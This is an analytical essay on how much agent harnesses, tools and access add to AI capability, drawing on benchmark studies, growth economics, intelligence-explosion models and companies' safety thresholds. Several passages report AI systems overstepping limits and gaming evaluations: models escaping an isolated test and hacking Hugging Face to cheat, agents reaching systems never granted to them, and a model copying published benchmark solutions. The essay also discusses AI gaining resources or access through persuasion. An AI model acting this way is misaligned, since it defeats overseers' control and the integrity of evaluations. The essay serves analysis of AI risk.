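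*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds the same pattern in a larger collection of results, which pools single tasks from several benchmarks. It attributes about 33% of the variance to task difficulty, 26% to the benchmark and only about 1% to the interaction between model and harness. A 1% share of the variance between single tasks is compatible with large differences between average scores.

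Testing a wide range of models makes the model's share of the score large, even if the harnesses behave the same way. We can see this by splitting the scores between model and harness for different selections of Li and colleagues' results on Terminal-Bench 4.

| Selection | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT in two harnesses | 22% | 11% | 66% |
| Claude and GPT in all four harnesses | 42% | 13% | 46% |
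| All five models in all four harnesses | 88% | 2% | 10% |

The last row includes DeepSeek V4 Pro, which solved between 2 and 6 of the 63 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra, which solved between 31 and 38. The other differences look small compared with that gap. The second row is the relevant one for a company choosing between two leading models, while the third is relevant for someone comparing leading models with much weaker ones.

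Wang and colleagues saw a similar shift on patient histories. They divided the variance from changing the harness by the variance from changing the model, and got 0.64 for all five models but 1.45 for three of them. They cite a study by Yunbei Zhang and colleagues that found a ratio of 7.8 for three leading models. The leaderboard gaps depend even more on which entries are included, because each is the difference between a best and a worst entry. One badly designed harness would widen the first gap without changing what the others can do.

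**Very easy and very hard tasks.** When models solve nearly every task, a better harness can add little to their scores. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved between 95.6% and 97.7% of the tasks in every harness, and changing the harness moved each model's score by less than 2 points. Inkling solved fewer tasks, and its results varied more, from 84.1% to 91.6%. Very hard tasks also hide differences between harnesses, as the medical data workflows did.

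**Percentage points or odds.** Differences near 0% and 100% look smaller in percentage points than in odds, which are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. The next table compares each model's worst and best results in the four harnesses that Li and colleagues ran with every model.

| Model | Worst | Best | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 of 63 | 38 of 63 | 11 | 1.6 |
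| GLM-5.3 | 20 of 63 | 27 of 63 | 11 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19 of 63 | 36 of 63 | 27 | 3.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 of 63 | 18 of 63 | 17 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 of 63 | 6 of 63 | 6 | 3.2 |

The harness added more than four times as many points to Claude's score as to DeepSeek's, but it raised both models' odds of solving a task by the same factor. DeepSeek's gain was only four tasks, which could easily be luck.

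An extreme case comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. In September 2026 its organiser, ARC Prize, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike, and 99.9% in a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the text the model sees. The gain is 37 percentage points. In log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), it is as large as a rise from 4% to 96%, although this comparison depends on a handful of failures because the second score is so close to 100%.

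ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models, which is sensible if the aim is to see which does better with equal support. The other score is a better guide to what OpenAI's customers could achieve with the same features. We can't tell from two scores for one model whether those features would help other models as much.

### Do the rankings really reverse?

In Li and colleagues' data, Claude beat GPT by 7.9 points in OpenHands and trailed it by 30.2 points in PI. With only 63 tasks, chance typically moves the difference between two such scores by 8 or 9 points. Claude's lead in OpenHands could therefore be luck, but GPT's lead in PI is hard to explain that way, so we can be fairly confident that the gap between the models depends on the harness.

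Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, found a similar pattern on 45 software repairs, with four attempts at each. In the OpenCode harness, MiniMax M3 solved 63% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 32%. In Codex, DeepSeek had a much smaller lead, 36% to 31%.

Some harness effects are far too big to be luck. Zhang and colleagues ran Kimi K2.7 on 100 tasks, four times each, from ClawMark, a benchmark of office work spread over several days. The model averaged 70 points out of 100 in OpenCode but only 12 in each of Codex and Pi. Nearly all the low-scoring runs ended normally, so crashes weren't the reason. In 40% of the Pi runs, the model at least once planned an action and didn't carry it out, but those runs scored about as badly as the other Pi runs, so this doesn't explain the gap either.

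Other causes are easier to find. Li and colleagues read the records of individual runs and found that PI sets no time limit on commands. In 34 runs, the agent waited for a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra usually sets its own time limits, which may be one reason it does well in PI. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating the same failed action. It stopped 55 runs, 48 of them because Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. On all three benchmarks, Kimi did best in openJiuwen, which recovers better from such mistakes.

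Comparisons on only a few tasks can mislead. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the harness altered one model's score by 4 out of 15 customer-service tasks, but rerunning another model with nothing changed altered its score by 2. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) also used reruns to measure chance variation. On a large pool of software repairs, eight of twelve differences between two harnesses for the same model were within 5 points. The larger differences had specific causes. For example, one model scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode, apparently because OpenCode didn't continue answers that had reached the length limit.

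A reversal would matter more for safety, but the evidence there is weaker. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether four models followed rules about how banks should treat customers. One model's compliance ranged from 82.1% of cases when it had to search for the bank's policy to 93.6% in a harness that reviewed its answers. The overall test for an interaction between model and harness gave p = 0.07, which means that if the harness affected every model equally, differences this large in its effect would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

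*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that the harness had little effect on safety scores on average. The interaction between harness and benchmark explained about three times as much of the variance as that average effect, though still only 1.5%. A harness that makes no difference on average may therefore raise safety scores on one benchmark and lower them on another, so the average is weak evidence that it won't reduce safety on a given benchmark.

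### Tools measured in training compute

Another approach is to estimate how many times more compute (the amount of calculation used in training) a model would need to do as well without the tool. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) calls this multiple the compute-equivalent gain. If a model scores 40% alone and 55% with a tool, and a model trained with five times the compute scores 55% without the tool, the tool's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

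Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results for tools, prompts, harnesses, ways of choosing among several answers and ways of generating better training data. Most of these techniques raised scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Adapting a model to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. This matters for proposals to limit AI by counting training compute, because people who didn't train a model could still improve it cheaply.

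The unit works well for a single task. The gain could serve as a general measure of what tools add only if it were the same on every task. We could then multiply a model's training compute by the gain and use the product as a single index. This is the separability condition again, and it fails. A web browser adds nothing on a question the model can already answer, but on a question about yesterday's news it helps more than any amount of training compute could, because the news didn't exist when the model was trained.

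Compressing old messages fails the condition whatever scale is used. On hospital websites, summaries helped, so their compute-equivalent gain was above 1. On ProgramBench, compression lowered scores, so its gain was below 1. The two tests used different versions of the technique in different models, but it is hard to see how a single number could describe its value.

The gain from a harness also changes as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers increasingly train models to plan, use tools and recover from errors without prompting. This has moved part of the gain from the harness into the model, so a technique that helped as much as five times the compute in 2023 may add little to a model that has already learned it.

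The 2026 experiments measure the harness's effect in score points rather than compute, but some of their figures allow a rough comparison with the gain from a newer model. On the leaderboard that Hu and colleagues used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8% of tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 66.4% in OpenHands. Its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 64.9% in mini-SWE-agent. On these repair tasks, a better harness therefore raised the score slightly more than a new version of the model did. On ProgramBench, the weaker models gained nothing consistent from the better harness, so for them its equivalent in model improvement would be roughly zero.

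### What these experiments hold fixed

Guo and colleagues list six jobs of a harness, including governing and checking the agent's actions. Zhang and colleagues also count enforcing permissions and budgets among a harness's functions, but they gave every harness the same permissions because a fair comparison of software requires it. Lin and colleagues gave every agent the same tools. The agents in Dan and colleagues' study and in *What Does a Harness Buy?* could reach nothing on the network except the model.

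Permissions that every agent has can't explain any of the variance in scores, just as identical machines in every firm can't explain differences in output. The shares in this section therefore measure the effect of the software around the model, which is only part of the model's affordances. We can't use them to predict what would happen if an agent gained a password, a bank account or control of a machine.

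In Dan and colleagues' work, permission to use the network evidently changed what an agent achieved by more than any of the harnesses did. While they were repairing their benchmark, a leading model with network access copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, only 237 of those successes held up. The other 114 are about 16% of the 731 tasks in the original benchmark, whereas changing the harness later moved scores by 0.9 to 7.5 points. They also cite a separate repair of the benchmark in which blocking such leaks turned 186 of one model's successes into failures and only 15 failures into successes. Both figures include some luck, and copying an answer isn't what the benchmark was meant to measure.

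Cost matters too, even when agents can't spend money themselves. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra solved 60% of tasks in PI at $4.66 per attempt and 52% in DeepSeek's harness at $19.94 per attempt. The scores differ by only 8 points, but with a budget of $1,000 for similar tasks, the model would solve about 129 in PI and about 26 in DeepSeek's harness. Most benchmarks let an agent finish each attempt regardless of cost, so their scores don't reflect this fivefold difference.

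## Can ability make up for missing tools, or obtain them?

The harness experiments gave every agent the same permissions, so they can't show how a better model would cope with fewer. Ability might substitute for a missing affordance, as when a good cook manages without a thermometer. It might also produce the affordance by letting the model obtain the tool, as when a good cook earns the money to buy a thermometer.

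### A hundredfold rise in ability

The CES function with equal weights is

y = (½c^ρ + ½a^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

We keep tools at a = 1 and start with ability at c = 1, which gives an output of 1. Then we raise ability to 100.

If σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and

y = 1/(½ × 1/100 + ½ × 1) = 1/0.505 = 1.98

The first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero as ability grows, so output can never exceed 1/½ = 2. If σ = 2, ρ is ½ and

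y = (½ × √100 + ½ × √1)² = 5.5² = 30.25

Here output has no ceiling, because √c keeps growing.

| σ | Output at c = 100 | Ceiling on output | Ability needed to make up for losing half the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | No amount is enough |
| 0.6 | 2.64 | 2.83 | 3.8 times as much |
| 0.83 | 5.99 | 32 | 2.2 times as much |
| 1 | 10 | None | 2 times as much |
| 2 | 30.25 | None | 1.7 times as much |

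The last column shows how far ability must rise to bring output back to 1 after halving the tools, starting from c = a = 1. With σ = 0.5, halving the tools lowers the ceiling on output from 2 to 1, so no finite ability can bring output back to 1.

An elasticity below 1 therefore covers very different cases. At 0.5, missing tools limit the worker almost at once, while at 0.83 greater ability can take her a long way before they do. The two cases barely differ if her ability only doubles, as was also true when tools doubled.

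The ceiling has the advantage over σ that it doesn't depend on how we measure ability. If output levels off no matter how far ability rises, it does so on every scale of ability, whereas σ can change with the scale.

### Intelligence and physical work

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu argue in *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work* (2025) that AI has such a ceiling. They divide the economy into intelligence work, which people can do online, and physical work, which needs a body in a particular place. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, even though they take a lot of thought.

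Kording gave Penn Today the example of restacking a table of books. A cleverer person might find a quicker way to do it, but hands need a certain minimum time to move the books.

In the model, P is the output of the physical sector, I is the output of the intelligence sector, and the economy's total output is

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, I^ρ goes to zero as I grows, and Y approaches τ^(1/ρ) × P. Kording and Marinescu use τ = 0.2 and σ = 0.6, for which τ^(1/ρ) is about 11. If P and I start out equal, even unlimited intelligence would multiply output by at most about 11. In a simulation where the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages rise quickly and then level off. When they set σ at 1.33 instead, there is no ceiling and wages can keep growing as AI does.

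Nobody has measured this elasticity directly. Kording and Marinescu took 0.6 from a study by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, who put the elasticity between capital and labour in American manufacturing at 0.5 to 0.7. Kording and Marinescu used that estimate because they saw capital as more like a physical input and labour as more like intelligence. That is a large step, because factory workers do physical work as well as think. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) also notes that the manufacturing estimates don't concern AI capital. The factor of 11 isn't a forecast either, because Kording and Marinescu chose τ to illustrate a particular path of wages.

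Other evidence is indirect. At their peak, computers and telecommunications added at most one percentage point to annual economic growth, and research productivity has been falling for decades. Danish workers who used AI chatbots saved only about 3% of their time.

These findings show diminishing returns, which can occur without a ceiling on output. With σ = 1 and tools fixed at 1, raising ability from 1 to 2 adds 0.41 to output and raising it from 100 to 101 adds only 0.05, yet output can grow without limit as ability rises. We therefore can't determine whether σ is 0.6 or 1 from evidence that more intelligence helps less and less.

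The model also assumes that the physical sector can't grow just because intelligence does. Kording and Marinescu defend this by comparing prices. An average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 thirty years later, while the price of a given piece of AI work has recently halved about every six months. But if poor software is the main limit on robots, better AI would enlarge P as well as I. The economist Noah Smith argues on his blog Noahpinion that data centres and robots are ordinary capital, so a society can build more of them by reinvesting part of its output. He expects each person to work with far more machines, though he doesn't expect output to explode.

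Kording and Marinescu answer this by redrawing the border between the sectors. If robots take over some physical work, we can rename the sectors "human domain" and "machine domain", and the same mathematics applies. The ceiling would then depend on the work that only people can do.

In *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland treated AI hardware as a separate kind of capital. They made their own estimate of how easily it replaces a bundle of skilled labour and equipment. The estimated elasticity is about 0.89, slightly below 1, so the two are weak complements.

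An elasticity of 0.89 gives a ceiling of about 270 when the weights are equal. Luduvice and Pinheiro put AI's weight in production at only 2.4%. At that weight, with both inputs starting at 1, unlimited AI would raise output by about a fifth. The ceiling therefore depends on the weight as well as the elasticity, and the weight may change. Quality-adjusted AI capital grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024, but was still less than 5% of the value of buildings and other structures.

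### Researchers and computing power

The same question arises inside AI companies. Researchers think of ways to improve AI software and use compute to test them. If AI systems could do this work, they might improve their own software, which would allow more and better AI researchers, and so on. Whether this could produce an "intelligence explosion" without more chips depends partly on whether extra research labour can make up for missing compute.

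Labour could plausibly replace compute, because careful researchers can choose better experiments and run them at a small scale. But compute could also plausibly remain necessary, because somebody eventually has to test an idea at full scale, however carefully they have thought about it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for the answer in what four AI companies bought between 2014 and 2024. A firm that keeps its costs down will use more compute per researcher as compute gets cheaper relative to wages, and the size of its response reveals σ:

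ln(compute/researchers) = σ × ln(wage/price of compute) + constant

They estimated σ at 2.58, which would make compute and labour good substitutes. If the price of compute halved relative to researchers' wages, firms would use about six times as much compute per researcher.

They also tried a version in which the input is the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest models. The price of compute fell over the decade, but training runs grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's wage. In this version, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

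| Data used | σ between labour and compute | σ between labour and frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 yearly observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Another way of pricing compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for other influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. But the 0.89 estimate is on the other side of 1, so even the finding that labour can replace compute depends on how one prices compute.

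The data also have a weakness that affects the second column more. Companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of their training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of frontier experiments is research compute divided by training compute, so this assumption makes it constant. They acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result.

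Whitfill and Wu's study is also limited as evidence about ability, because it counted staff and treated them as interchangeable. Making each researcher better might reduce the number of experiments needed, even where doubling the number of researchers would not. Companies could not hire researchers ten times as good as the best, so their past spending can't show what such researchers would do.

If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort. An explosion would then require each advance to make the next so much easier that progress would explode even with a fixed number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion is possible.

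Even when there is a ceiling, it can be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example with ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) in which an unlimited supply of AI researchers speeds up software progress about 30 times, close to the 32 in the equal-weight table. One objection to using this formula at all is that the ratio of labour to compute has already changed by several orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. The objection is weaker if the scarce input is frontier experiments.

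Later work hasn't settled the matter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute mixed and says it is unclear whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Whitfill himself seems to have concluded that the existing data are inadequate. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, he and Ho say that the debate rests on data and assumptions "shakier than most people realize". A trial could randomly assign research teams different amounts of compute and measure how much having better researchers, or more of them, makes up for having less compute.

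### More ability, or a wider range of it

So far we have treated "ability" as a quantity that we can increase, but an AI system can improve either by doing its present tasks faster or by learning to do new ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that if AI can help with only some research tasks, human labour could become the bottleneck.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) has a formula for this. Let α be the share of research tasks that AI can do, L the amount of human labour, and σ the elasticity between tasks, which is below 1. With unlimited AI work on the tasks it can do, research capacity can't exceed

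L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

When σ = 0.5, the exponent is 2. If AI can do half the tasks, the ceiling is four times what the humans could do alone. At 90% it is 100 times, and at 99% it is 10,000 times.

The 90% case shows where these numbers come from. People can put ten times as much work into each of the tasks left to them. Only a tenth of the tasks that used to hold research back still do, which gives another factor of ten. Multiplying the two factors gives 100.

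Faster or cheaper AI only brings research closer to the ceiling, while AI that can do more kinds of task raises it. The ceiling of 2 in the first table assumes that the tools do something the worker can't learn to do. If a model learns to multiply reliably, it no longer needs a calculator, and not having one no longer limits it.

Learning can't make up for some missing affordances. Knowing exactly how to draft a payment order doesn't give a model authority over the account. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes a laboratory with millions of hours of AI work that makes little progress because it can't run enough experiments or nobody has the authority to act on the results. As models learn more, the things they lack are increasingly things other people own or control, which the models would have to obtain.

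### Capital that productivity brings

Economists met a similar problem when they tried to explain why some countries are richer than others. In the growth model that Solow published in 1956, people save a fixed share of output and invest it in machines. With a capital share of one third,

Y = K^(1/3) × (A × L)^(2/3)

where K is capital, L is the number of workers and A is their productivity. Suppose A doubles. At first the machines are the same as before, so output rises by a factor of 2^(2/3), or 1.59.

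But if people save a fixed share of output, they invest more when output rises. Capital then grows until new investment just covers wear and tear. Since investment is a fixed share of output and wear is a fixed share of capital, this growth stops when the ratio of capital to output returns to its original level. By then, both capital and output have doubled. If machines wear out at 6% a year and nothing else changes, the first half of the adjustment takes about 17 years.

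Should the machines or the productivity get the credit for the step from 1.59 to 2? An economist who compares capital per worker before and after sees twice as many machines and credits them with a factor of 2^(1/3), or 1.26. Peter Klenow and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare argued in 1997 for crediting productivity, because without the rise in productivity nobody would have built the extra machines. They used the ratio of capital to output instead, in the same rearrangement that the migration study relied on:

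Y/L = A × (K/Y)^(1/2)

In the next table, both countries start out the same and end up twice as rich.

| What changed | Capital per worker | Capital-output ratio | Capital's share of the gain, using capital per worker | Capital's share of the gain, using the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity doubled | 2 times | Unchanged | One third | None |
| People saved four times as large a share | 8 times | 4 times | All | All |

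Using the ratio shifts credit from capital to productivity only for machines that were added because productivity rose. If people decide to save more, the resulting growth is still credited to capital.

### Which affordances count towards capability?

The same rule works for AI systems. A system's capability includes the affordances it gains by its own ability, but not those that people grant it.

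Suppose two agents each control $1,000. One got $100 from its owner and earned the rest, while the other got the full amount from its owner. If both agents had run on much weaker models and their owners had made the same decisions, the first would not have earned its $900, but the second would still have $1,000. The $900 should therefore be attributed to capability. Before the first agent earns that money, what it could do with it is a reachable capability in Sharkey and colleagues' sense.

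We can use the rule to compare models. If a better model turns the same $100 into $2,000, the extra $1,000 counts towards its capability. But the rule doesn't measure how much of the first agent's money is due to the agent. Without the $100 and a bank account, that agent might have earned nothing, just as a productive country that saves nothing builds no machines.

Growth theory can credit productivity with the capital it brings, even though in Solow's model that capital also depends on people choosing to save. A strict analogy would credit an AI model with any access that customers give it because it works well. For AI, it makes more sense to treat that access as something the customers granted, because they could have decided otherwise and crediting the model would hide their decision.

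Persuasion is a harder case, because an employee who is talked into revealing a password does hand it over, but only because the model was persuasive. It seems best to count access as granted only when the people responsible for the system knew what they were giving the model and why, which means this password counts towards the model's capability.

A one-hour test with a fixed set of tools measures something like the 1.59. A system that works for months and can add to its tools may get closer to the 2, or exceed it, even if the model doesn't change.

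Sometimes a tool should get part of the credit for a person's ability, as with the abacus-trained children, who owed some of their ability to an abacus that somebody gave them.

### Would a capable enough system bring its own resources?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI system would have a reason to acquire money, computers and materials because they are useful for almost any goal. His argument is about motive, and the system would also need a way to acquire them.

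Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work on the dangers of advanced AI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an AI much more intelligent than people wouldn't need hands of its own, because it could get people to act for it. Their larger point is that our ancestors started with no factories or laboratories and used their intelligence to produce them, so giving an AI few tools would only delay it.

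The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and think people can limit an AI's power without limiting its intelligence. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly and to let a system make important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. They also argue that other people will have AI and can use it to defend themselves.

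They also doubt that ability can rise very far in the tasks that matter most for gaining power. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, they predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, because much of the error comes from chance and human forecasters are already near the limit. Smith takes this possibility seriously, but replies that AI could have huge effects without being wiser than people. Anyone with enough computers can run many copies of a model, which is impossible with a person.

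The history argument is weaker than it looks when applied to a single AI system, because large numbers of people built their tools over thousands of years, with no opponent who already had better ones. But it does show that starting without tools doesn't set a permanent limit.

Neither side puts the dispute in terms of a production function, but a simple one shows what much of it turns on. Let a system with resources a produce

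y = c × a^β

where β is the percentage by which output rises when resources rise by 1%. Suppose the system's resources in the next period are a fraction s of what it produced in this one. They stop changing when a = s × c × a^β, which gives

a = (s × c)^(1/(1 − β))

Now let a better model double c, so that the same resources yield twice the output.

| β | Resources in the long run after c doubles |
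|---|---|
| ⅓ | 2.8 times |
| ½ | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | Unlimited growth once s × c is above 1 |

If each extra dollar or computer is worth much less than the last, better models end up with somewhat more resources. If it is worth nearly as much, a modest improvement in a model brings a vast increase in its resources. Yudkowsky and Soares's view requires this second case, with β close to 1, at least for a while. Copying raises β, since a second copy of a model can do as much as the first if there is work for it. Crowded markets, slow physical processes and rivals who respond lower it.

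Institutions also affect s, the share that a system gets to keep and reuse. A bank reduces s by freezing the system's account, and an owner reduces it by collecting the profits. In the formula, halving s cancels a doubling of c. When β is 0.9, halving s shrinks the system's long-run resources by a factor of 1,024, so the feedback that would amplify the effect of ability amplifies the effect of enforcement equally. Enforcement can offset growing ability only if it is effective and keeps pace with c.

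Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about gradual trust applies better to access that people knowingly give than to access that a system obtains without asking. METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents under test had reached computer systems that nobody had given them access to. Access to a computer system is still a much smaller gain than control of a factory or a power station, which other people own, guard and can switch off.

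## Should a danger limit for AI be set on capability, on affordance or on both together?

A danger limit is a rule about when an AI system needs extra safeguards or shouldn't run at all. Suppose some harm becomes possible when capability times affordance, c × a, reaches 20. The table applies three limits to four systems. A cap of 5 blocks any system at 5 or above.

| System | c | a | c × a | Harmful? | Cap of 5 on c | Cap of 5 on a | Limit of 20 on c × a |
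|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1 | 10 | No | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Q | 4 | 6 | 24 | Yes | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| R | 2 | 12 | 24 | Yes | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| S | 20 | 1 | 20 | Yes | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |

The cap on capability classifies only S correctly. It blocks P, which is harmless, and allows Q and R. Moving the cap doesn't help, because any cap loose enough to allow P also allows Q and R. The cap on affordance classifies P, Q and R correctly but allows S, and no other cap on affordance could separate S from P, since both have a = 1. The limit on the product classifies all four correctly.

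It does so because we made the harm depend on the product. The table also assumes that somebody knows both numbers and that they don't change. People who would judge the model alone, or mainly its setting, have reasons to doubt one of these assumptions.

### The case for a limit on the model

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model has a capability if there is at least one set of background conditions in which it would reliably succeed whenever it "tried". They hold fixed the model's architecture, the numbers that training produced, and the definitions of the task and of success at it. A tester may change everything else, including the prompt, the method of picking the next word and any software around the model.

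Their example of a person is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He still has this ability in a room so badly lit that he gets the answers wrong.

"Trying" needs a definition that works for a program. Harding and Sharadin test for it mainly by changing the question. If a model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" is really adding, its answer should change when we replace 23 with 24, and stay the same when we ask for "the sum of 23 and 34". A model told to output 57 whatever the question will get the sum right but fail the first check. The tester discards answers that weren't attempts, so this correct answer wouldn't count as evidence of ability, and by the same rule a refusal wouldn't count as evidence of inability.

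This matters for safety because many safeguards stop a model from using an ability it still has. Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect content filter that catches every harmful answer. The model and filter together can't do the harm, but the filter only masks the model's ability to do it. A thief who copies the model without the filter can use that ability.

A cap on capability then makes sense as a joint limit for people who can't control a. Suppose a developer publishes a model for anyone to download and expects no user to be able to supply affordances above 4. On that assumption, harm becomes possible once c reaches 5, which is the cap in the table. The cap blocks P because P would become harmful with one more unit of tools. It doesn't block Q and R, which are harmful because their owners have more tools than the developer expected.

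The phrase "at least one set of background conditions" is the weak point because, as with absolute capabilities, the conditions could include a much stronger model that does the task. Harding and Sharadin partly answer this by saying that very complex software around a model, such as a chain of several models, may amount to a new model. But they also regard the boundary between a model and the software around it as largely a convention. They think it makes sense to count a feature as part of the model if it stays the same in every evaluation. A browser that testers never switch off could therefore become part of the model, and its contribution would count as capability.

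We can also define ability more narrowly, as what a model can do in one deployment. To test a public chatbot's ability in this sense, we change only what its users can change, usually the prompt. A limit on this kind of ability already applies to the model and its setting together.

### The case for a limit on the setting

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in March 2024, in *AI safety is not a model property*, that we can't answer most questions about safety until we specify where and how people use the model. One of their examples is a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may just mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which is not in the model's input, so a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

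They make a similar argument about disinformation. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise true stories for someone who then adds misleading context. They cite research in which true but misleading posts did 50 times as much as false ones to increase vaccine hesitancy. They want the main defences to be outside the model, at the places where an attacker has to use its output. For example, email scanners and lists of malicious websites work whether a person or a machine wrote the email.

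Narayanan and Kapoor limit the claim mainly to misuse and accept a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that the model can't detect whether the person consented. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, agrees with many of their points but objects to the blanket claim. Some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, so people have to choose case by case.

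Their argument is strongest when a model does one small job for a stranger. It is weaker when an agent chooses the victim, writes the email, builds the fake page and uses the stolen password, because the agent has then seen the context of the whole attack. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test, exploited an unknown flaw and broken into the AI company Hugging Face for information that helped them cheat on the test. Carter Musheno describes the incident in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a post for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In this case, no human attacker was hiding the purpose of the work from the models. More affordances often bring more context, so training a model to refuse can become more useful as its access grows.

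The two positions are compatible because Harding and Sharadin describe what a model can do, while Narayanan and Kapoor describe what determines whether harm follows. In the production function, capability (c) can be a property of the model alone even though harm depends on both capability and affordance (a).

François Chollet's view that human intelligence lies mostly in civilisation gives a more radical reason to look beyond the model. In a 2017 essay, he also argued that people with exceptionally high test scores rarely achieve extraordinary things. He inferred that no single mind, human or artificial, could start an intelligence explosion by improving itself. He thought that only a whole civilisation improves its own abilities, and that it does so at a roughly steady pace even when it puts far more people and money into science.

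AI results since then support the premise better than the inference. Language models became useful by learning from an enormous written record, which is the kind of outside resource Chollet had in mind. But much of that record's content is now stored in the model, so a new copy doesn't need the years of upbringing and schooling that a person does.

The crossed experiments also show how much capability matters in a fixed setting. In every harness, GPT-6 Astra solved at least five times as many command-line tasks as DeepSeek V4 Pro, so if the setting imposes a ceiling, the weaker model was far below it. The models weren't asked to improve themselves, so these tests don't show whether an explosion is possible, but they do count against a danger limit that ignores capability.

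### What the companies' thresholds measure

Large AI companies publish frameworks listing the abilities that would lead them to add safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's framework defined capability levels and the protections each one required. The version in force since July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), labels its column of thresholds "Capability or usage threshold", and the entries differ in how much of the setting they include. The table compares these entries with the cyberattack threshold described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

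| Threshold | Capability it requires | What it assumes about users, tools or access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known types of chemical or biological weapon | Ability to "significantly help" with making and using them | A user with a basic technical background, such as a science degree |
| Anthropic: new types of chemical or biological weapon | Ability to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
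| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | "Moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge" | People rely on the system heavily, and it has "extensive access to sensitive assets" |
| Anthropic: automated AI research | Ability to replace all of its research scientists and engineers | Costs within a factor of five of theirs |
| OpenAI: Critical in cybersecurity | Ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance | "The right tools and access" |

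Only the threshold for misaligned AI requires the system to already have access to something. It is set on capability and affordance together, so a devious model with no access doesn't meet it, and neither does a simple program trusted with access. The two weapons thresholds instead describe the user, who has to supply the laboratory and materials.

Anthropic's research threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. To judge how much automation contributed, Anthropic would have to separate the effect of its models from the effects of more staff and more computing power. This is the problem of dividing credit among inputs, all of which have been growing at once.

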